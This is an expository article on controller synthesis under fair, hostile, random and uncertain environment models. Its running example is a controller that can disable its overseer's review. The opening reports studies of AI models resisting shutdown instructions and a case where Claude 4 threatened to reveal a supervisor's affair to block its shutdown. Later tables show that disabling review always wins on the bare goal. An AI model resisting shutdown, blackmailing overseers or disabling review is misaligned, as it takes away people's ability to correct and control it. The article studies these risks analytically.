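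Palisade draws a different conclusion. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, the group found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it, and argued that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. The 97% rate supports this concern. It also limits Thorstad's point about a single model, because his figures for the effect of an instruction come from user messages, which models obeyed more often.

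The two sides' results are compatible. A model told only to finish its task is in roughly the position of a controller at state 7, so we would expect it to interfere, given its goal. Interference is harder to explain when the model has been told to allow shutdown. The model may put the task first, or it may misunderstand how to comply. The DeepMind re-test favours misunderstanding for the three models it covered, though giving a model a reason to shut down could also change which instruction it puts first.

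Thorstad also discusses a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which a system tried to influence its overseer directly. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the nine-state example, the controller can avoid the overseer's decision but cannot influence it.

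## Choosing the environment model, and the cost of choosing wrongly

An environment is rarely entirely hostile, random or helpful. For example, an overseer rules on submissions deliberately, but a network may lose one in a hundred by chance. An engineer can therefore choose a model for each uncertain move separately by asking five questions about the move.

| Question about the move | What depends on the answer |
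|---|---|
| Does an agent with aims make it? | If not, chance is the natural model. If so, past frequencies may stop holding once the agent reacts to the controller. |
| Does that agent see the controller's move first? | If not, the controller may gain by choosing at random, as in Left-or-Right. |
| Does the situation recur? | If not, a fairness assumption adds nothing, because it only concerns moves available infinitely often. |
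| Does the engineer know the probabilities? | If not, the almost-sure region is still computable, but the chance of meeting a deadline is not. |
| Is a bad outcome final? | If so, one unlucky draw loses, and the state falls outside the almost-sure region. |

In the example, the decision at state 4 can recur, so a fairness assumption is worth considering there. A stop at state 6 is final, so relying on approval there makes sense only if the engineer trusts the overseer or can accept a known risk.

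### Fair and hostile labels for each action

In *dual planning*, an engineer labels each action with an uncertain outcome as either fair or hostile. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) illustrates this with a game on a grid of three rows and two columns. An agent starts in the left column, directly opposite an opponent, and must reach the right column. It can cross only when the opposite cell is empty. Each vertical move may move the agent zero, one or two cells, while the opponent moves at most one cell per turn.

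If the agent's moves are modeled as fair and the opponent as hostile, the agent can keep moving up and down until a long jump leaves the opponent behind, and then cross. If the agent's moves were modeled as hostile too, every jump could cover zero cells and no plan would work. If the opponent were modeled as fair, the agent could wait for it to wander off, but a real opponent would defeat that plan by staying put.

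*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check a plan when its actions are labelled fair or hostile. The check works backwards from the goal, starting with goal states, which all pass. Any other state passes if the plan uses a fair action there and at least one outcome passes, or if it uses a hostile action and all outcomes pass. The plan works if every state it can reach passes.

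In the nine-state example, there are eight ways to label the overseer's decisions at 2, 4 and 6, but they produce only two regions:

- The label at 4 decides whether states 3 and 4 are in the region.
- The label at 2 leaves the region unchanged, because the controller can always disable review at 1. But if 2 is fair, the controller no longer has to.
- The label at 6 changes nothing. Under a fair label, 6 itself passes because approval leads to g, but a plan that goes there can also reach d, which never passes.

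Fairness can also be conditional. Rodriguez and colleagues allow the assumption that some actions are fair on any play where certain other actions occur only finitely often. For example, we could assume that an overseer will eventually approve the work if the controller stops revising it. A controller could rely on this if it revised ten times and then kept resubmitting the same version, but not if it revised after every hold. Bonet and Geffner's assumption about piles of blocks has the same form.

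A small problem from Rodriguez and colleagues shows how much depends on the assumptions. Action a leads from the start to one of two middle states, and action b leads from either of those back to the start or on to the goal. The only possible plan alternates a and b.

| Assumption | Does the plan work? |
|---|---|
| both actions are hostile | no |
| both are fair | yes |
| only a is fair | no |
| only b is fair | yes |
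| a is fair if b stops recurring, and b is hostile | no |
| a is fair, and b is fair if a stops recurring | no |
| b is fair, and a is fair if b stops recurring | yes |
| each is fair if the other stops recurring | no |

The plan works only if b is unconditionally fair. A play that never reaches the goal uses both actions forever, so it never satisfies either condition in the table.

Planning with mixed labels takes more computation. Rodriguez and colleagues tested their planner, FOND-ASP, against STRIX, a synthesis tool for temporal logic, on problems that combine fair, hostile and conditionally fair actions. Each run was limited to half an hour and 8 GB of memory. On the largest unsolvable problem that STRIX finished, which had 64 states, STRIX took 873 seconds and FOND-ASP took 0.21 seconds. On the largest solvable problem that STRIX finished, which had 128 states, they took 237 and 1.55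 seconds. But FOND-ASP ran out of memory at about 1,000 states, and it solved only a tiny fraction of the standard strong and strong-cyclic benchmarks, which have tens of thousands of reachable states or more.

Geffner and Geffner's planner, FOND-SAT, avoids listing the states by encoding the whole problem as a logical formula. Changing the labels changes only a few clauses. FOND-SAT is one of the two planners that FONDANT was later compared with. They ran the dual version on grids of up to ten rows, which is too narrow a test to show how it would do on other problems.

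### Probabilities known only within a range

Sometimes an engineer knows only that a probability lies within some interval. Each state then has a lower value, computed with the allowed probabilities that are worst for the controller, and an upper value, computed with those that are best for it.

Suppose the overseer stops the controller at state 6 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The value of state 6 then lies between 0.8 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9, the state is in the winning region if we assume the most favourable probability, 0.05, but not if we assume the least favourable, 0.2. The almost-sure region is the same under both assumptions, because a stop is possible either way.

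If the approval probability at state 4 lies between 0.01 and 0.5, states 3 and 4 stay in the almost-sure region, but the average wait can be anywhere from 2 to 100 reviews. If the interval starts at 0, both states leave the region under the unfavourable reading.

The guarantee also depends on whether the unknown probability stays fixed. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) points out that earlier work let uncertain transition probabilities vary independently from round to round, which makes the guarantees overly pessimistic. Suppose a controller succeeds if the overseer's two rulings agree, and the overseer approves with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is the same both times, the controller succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5. If p may change between rulings, the worst case is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, and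 the probability of success falls to 0.32.

### One strategy for several candidate environments

Raskin and Sankur study how to control an environment that is one of several known MDPs without knowing which one. Their example is a medical treatment that must work for two populations of patients when doctors cannot tell in advance which population a patient belongs to. A single strategy must succeed in both models, although it can react to how the patient responds.

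The region for two candidates can be smaller than either candidate's own region. Suppose one overseer never approves at state 4 but always approves at 6, while another approves half the time at both. The controller wins almost surely from g, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 with the first overseer, and from g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 with the second. If it has to win with both, only g, 1, 2, 5 and 7 remain. The region against a hostile overseer is the same, even though neither candidate is always hostile.

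The joint region can even be smaller than the overlap. Suppose a controller must submit either a short report or a long one, and one candidate overseer accepts only short reports while the other accepts only long ones. A controller that knew which overseer it had would always succeed. Without that knowledge, the outcome depends on what else it can do:

- If it can resubmit after a rejection, it tries the other length and succeeds with both overseers.
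- If a rejection is final, no strategy succeeds with probability above 1/2 against both.
- If it can first watch the overseer rule on other people's work, and the two candidates approve such work at different rates, it can make its chance of error as small as it likes but never zero.

In the last case the controller wins limit-surely but not almost surely. The two coincide in an ordinary MDP, so not knowing the environment can create a gap between them, as simultaneous moves do in Hide-or-Run.

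Raskin and Sankur bound the number of observations needed by 2 ln(1/ε)/(d₂ − d₁)², where d₁ and d₂ are the candidates' rates and ε is the acceptable chance of guessing wrongly. With rates of 40% and 60% and a 1% chance of error, 231 observations are enough. With rates of 49% and 51%, the bound is 23,026.

For two candidates, the almost-sure region takes polynomial time to compute. The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can win in both models. Within that set, it keeps the states from which the controller can stay in the set whatever move either model allows. If the controller can still win in each model using only the remaining moves, it can win in both by tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two winning strategies. Eventually the coin selects the right strategy for enough steps in a row to reach the goal. If the environment makes a move that only one candidate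 allows, the controller can rule out the other.

With more candidates, the controller must track which ones its observations have ruled out. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, explains that the list of remaining candidates can only shrink, because the environment does not change during a play. Ten candidates still allow 1,023 lists. Deciding whether the controller can reach its goal with probability 1 takes polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates, but is PSPACE-complete when the number is part of the input. That is still easier than the same question for general MDPs with hidden states, which is EXPTIME-complete.

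Reaching the goal with a chosen probability below 1 is harder. Raskin and Sankur prove that this problem is NP-hard even for two candidates whose graphs have no cycles except self-loops.

### Some goals surely, others with high probability

Engineers may also want different guarantees for different goals in the same environment. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, study strategies that meet one goal on every play and others with given probabilities.

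Their example is a game show where the prizes are a bike and a surfboard. A red die has three faces marked "roll again", two that win the bike, and one that wins both prizes. The contestant can switch at any time to a green die, which always wins the surfboard and ends the game. The show is live, so the contestant has to set a limit on red rolls in advance.

With a limit of n red rolls, the contestant wins the bike with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. This is 0.875 for three rolls and about 0.999 for ten, but it is below 1 for any finite n. The contestant can roll the red die without limit to win the bike almost surely, or use the green die to guarantee that the show ends, but cannot do both.

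The same conflict arises at state 3 of the nine-state example if the controller can give up. It can surely finish in g or d by giving up at once, and it can reach g with probability 1 by always submitting. No strategy does both, so checking the two requirements separately would miss the conflict. But if the approval probability is 0.5, the controller can submit seven times and then give up, which surely ends the play and reaches g with probability 0.992.

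Berthon and colleagues show that if the sure goal is achievable from every state, the controller can combine it with any probabilities strictly below the best attainable ones. Deciding whether the controller can reach the best probabilities exactly is harder, and their algorithm for that takes exponential time.

### Agents with goals of their own

An agent that is neither hostile nor helpful may have other goals. *Rational synthesis* gives each agent a goal and assumes that the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Probabilistic Strategies* (Koide, Takata and Seki, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In the cooperative form, at least one equilibrium must achieve the controller's goal. In the non-cooperative form, the controller commits to a strategy and must achieve its goal in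 every equilibrium that the other agents' strategies can then form. Koide and colleagues call the cooperative form optimistic because a controller can rarely suggest strategies to all the other agents.

The overseer's goal determines the region in the example:

| Overseer's goal | Non-cooperative region | Cooperative region |
|---|---|---|
| approve the work | all except d | all except d |
| switch the controller off | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 | g, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
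| keep the work from being completed | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 | g, 1, 2, 5, 7 |

The cooperative and non-cooperative forms differ in the middle row. An overseer that wants to switch the controller off cannot do so from state 4, so approving and holding are equally good for it. In the cooperative form, the engineer can pick the equilibrium where the overseer approves. The non-cooperative form also counts the equilibrium where the overseer holds forever, so an indifferent overseer can be as damaging as a hostile one.

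Another weakness of ordinary equilibria is that an agent can influence others with threats it would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*, exclude such threats by requiring an equilibrium after every possible history. For reachability goals and a fixed number of agents, they solve the non-cooperative problem in polynomial time. Chance moves make the problem harder. Koide and colleagues give a triple-exponential algorithm for memoryless strategies and general goals, and prove that no algorithm can solve a close variant, even when every agent only wants to reach certain final states.

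Rational synthesis suits agents whose goals the engineer knows. If the engineer guesses the goal wrongly, the guarantee may not hold. For example, a controller that submits at state 7 because the engineer assumed the overseer wants to approve will fail if the overseer wants to stop it.

### What a mismatch costs in the example

Suppose an engineer builds a controller for one overseer and it meets another. Starting from state 1, with a random overseer who approves half the time, the number of moves to g is as follows:

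| Controller's strategy | Hostile overseer | Random overseer | Helpful overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| disable review at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| submit up to three times, then disable review | 8 | 3.75 on average | 2 |
| always submit | never arrives | 4 on average | 2 |

From state 7, with a random overseer who approves nine times in ten, the probabilities of success are:

| Controller's strategy | Hostile overseer | Random overseer | Helpful overseer |
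|---|---|---|---|
| disable review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| submit and rely on approval | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The controller that disables review is never worse than the others if we judge only whether and when it reaches g. The tables do not show whether a controller overrides the overseer. Disabling review at once overrides every overseer, including one who would have approved immediately. Submitting three times before disabling review overrides the random overseer in one case out of eight and never overrides the helpful one. An engineer who wants to keep the review has to account for these overrides separately, because the goal only specifies reaching g.

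Which row the engineer gets depends on the solver as well as the model. From state 1, a solver for the random model can return any of the three strategies, because all of them reach g with probability 1. How the solver breaks ties then determines whether the controller would still be guaranteed to reach g if the overseer became hostile.

Repetition can also help the controller notice a mistake. If the overseer approved half the time, ten holds in a row would happen once in 1,024 tries, so a controller at state 1 could reasonably change its model after seeing them. From state 7, the controller gets no evidence that the overseer is hostile until the stop.

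### Planners and robots built on one model

Early planning competitions give some evidence of how controllers perform in environments they were not designed for. Geffner and Geffner recall that the best planner in the first competition for MDPs was FF-replan, which ignored randomness when it planned and made new plans during execution. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux argued that the competition problems seldom contained avoidable dead ends. Similarly, in the nine-state example, replanning works from state 3 but not after a stop at state 6.

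Geffner and Geffner built new problems to test planners that start from the same optimistic assumption. In their Islands problem, an agent must get from one island to another. Swimming is the shorter route, but the agent may drown. The bridge is safe once the agent has moved some animals off it. Both planners below look for complete strong-cyclic plans, so neither would accept a plan that risks drowning. PRP, however, searches for plans as if it could choose the outcomes, and discards plans that turn out not to work.

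| Problems | PRP solved | FOND-SAT solved |
|---|---|---|
| Islands, smaller (30) | 76% | 100% |
| Islands, larger (30) | 26% | 96% |
| Miner, smaller (30) | 26% | 100% |
| Miner, larger (21) | 6% | 100% |

PRP did better on most of the older benchmarks, and FOND-SAT had difficulty finding plans that needed more than about 30 controller states. Optimistic search for a plan therefore works well when few short routes are traps. These figures measure whether a planner finds a plan within an hour, not how the plan performs in practice.

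*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) argues that modelling a person working near a robot arm as an adversary makes the robot overly conservative and "unfriendly", while modelling the person as random ignores that people have objectives. The paper instead uses a stochastic game, where the person chooses actions strategically but both the person and the robot may fail to carry out their chosen actions.

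Earlier methods kept the hostile model solvable by assuming that the person would intervene at most k times. Muvvala and colleagues point out that with k = 30, the robot acts after the thirtieth intervention as though there will be no more, even though thirty interventions are good evidence that there will be. They try two replacements for this limit. The first fixes the ratio of the person's actions to the robot's. With one action each, the person can undo everything the robot does, so the robot still has no guarantee. The second gives the person a 5% chance in every state of stopping for good. After 59 such chances, the probability that the person is still intervening is below 5%.

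A small amount of randomness can have the same effect on the nine-state example. Suppose a hostile overseer makes the opposite move by mistake with probability 0.05. A controller at state 3 then reaches g with probability 1 after an average of 20 reviews, so the region grows from five states to seven. State 6 stays outside because the probability of reaching g from there is at most 0.05.

The more general model is still practical for small tasks. With three objects, the computation time rose from half a second to 75 seconds as the number of locations grew from 7 to 13 and the number of states from about 8,500 to 400,000. With five objects and nine locations, there were 2.3 million states and finding a strategy took 678 seconds. With a tenth location, the computer ran out of memory.

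Muvvala and colleagues also had a robot play tic-tac-toe against a person when either might put a marker in the wrong cell. A robot told to maximise its own chance of winning tended to play in crowded areas, where it had fewer empty cells to hit by mistake. A robot told to minimise the person's chance of winning left empty cells around the person's best move, so that the person was more likely to miss. Both cases used the same physical model and differed only in the robot's goal. The study reports computation times and examples of play, but no success rates, and it does not test a strategy built for one model of the person against a different model. It is therefore better evidence that richer models are feasible than that they improve results with real people.

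### For and against worst-case models

The main argument for an adversarial model is that it needs no probability estimates. An overseer's approval rate may have been estimated during a lenient period, or from submissions unlike the ones the controller will make, and an agent with aims may change its behaviour once it sees what the controller does. None of these errors affects a sure-winning strategy, as long as the graph lists every possible move.

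Computing the almost-sure region does not require exact rates either, only a chance of approval that stays above some fixed minimum. This assumption is much weaker than a precise estimate, and it is reasonable for a thrown die or a slipping gripper. It is harder to justify when approval depends on an agent's future behaviour. The increasingly sceptical overseer described earlier violates it, and a person may have decided never to approve.

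One objection to adversarial models is that they often leave the controller with no winning strategy. From state 3, a synthesis tool reports only that the controller cannot win, although submitting would succeed with most overseers. The usual reply is that the engineer can still ask for a best-effort strategy, or relax the model at the one move that blocks success. The negative result is useful for this because it identifies the move on which success depends. It is a poor guide if the engineer responds with a convenient assumption that nobody has reason to believe, such as a limit of 30 interventions.

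The other objection is that a hostile model produces a controller that treats everyone as an opponent. An engineer can address this by also requiring the strategy to be non-conflicting. Both requirements can be met in the maze with two robots, but not at state 1 of the example if the overseer's goal is to approve the work, so the engineer has to give up one of them there.

The harm done by a hostile label therefore depends on the move it is applied to. Changing the label at state 6 from random to hostile does not alter the best move at 7, but the same change at state 2 forces the controller to disable review eventually. The hostile label is hardest to justify at state 2, unless the engineer needs a deadline or has reason to expect endless holds.
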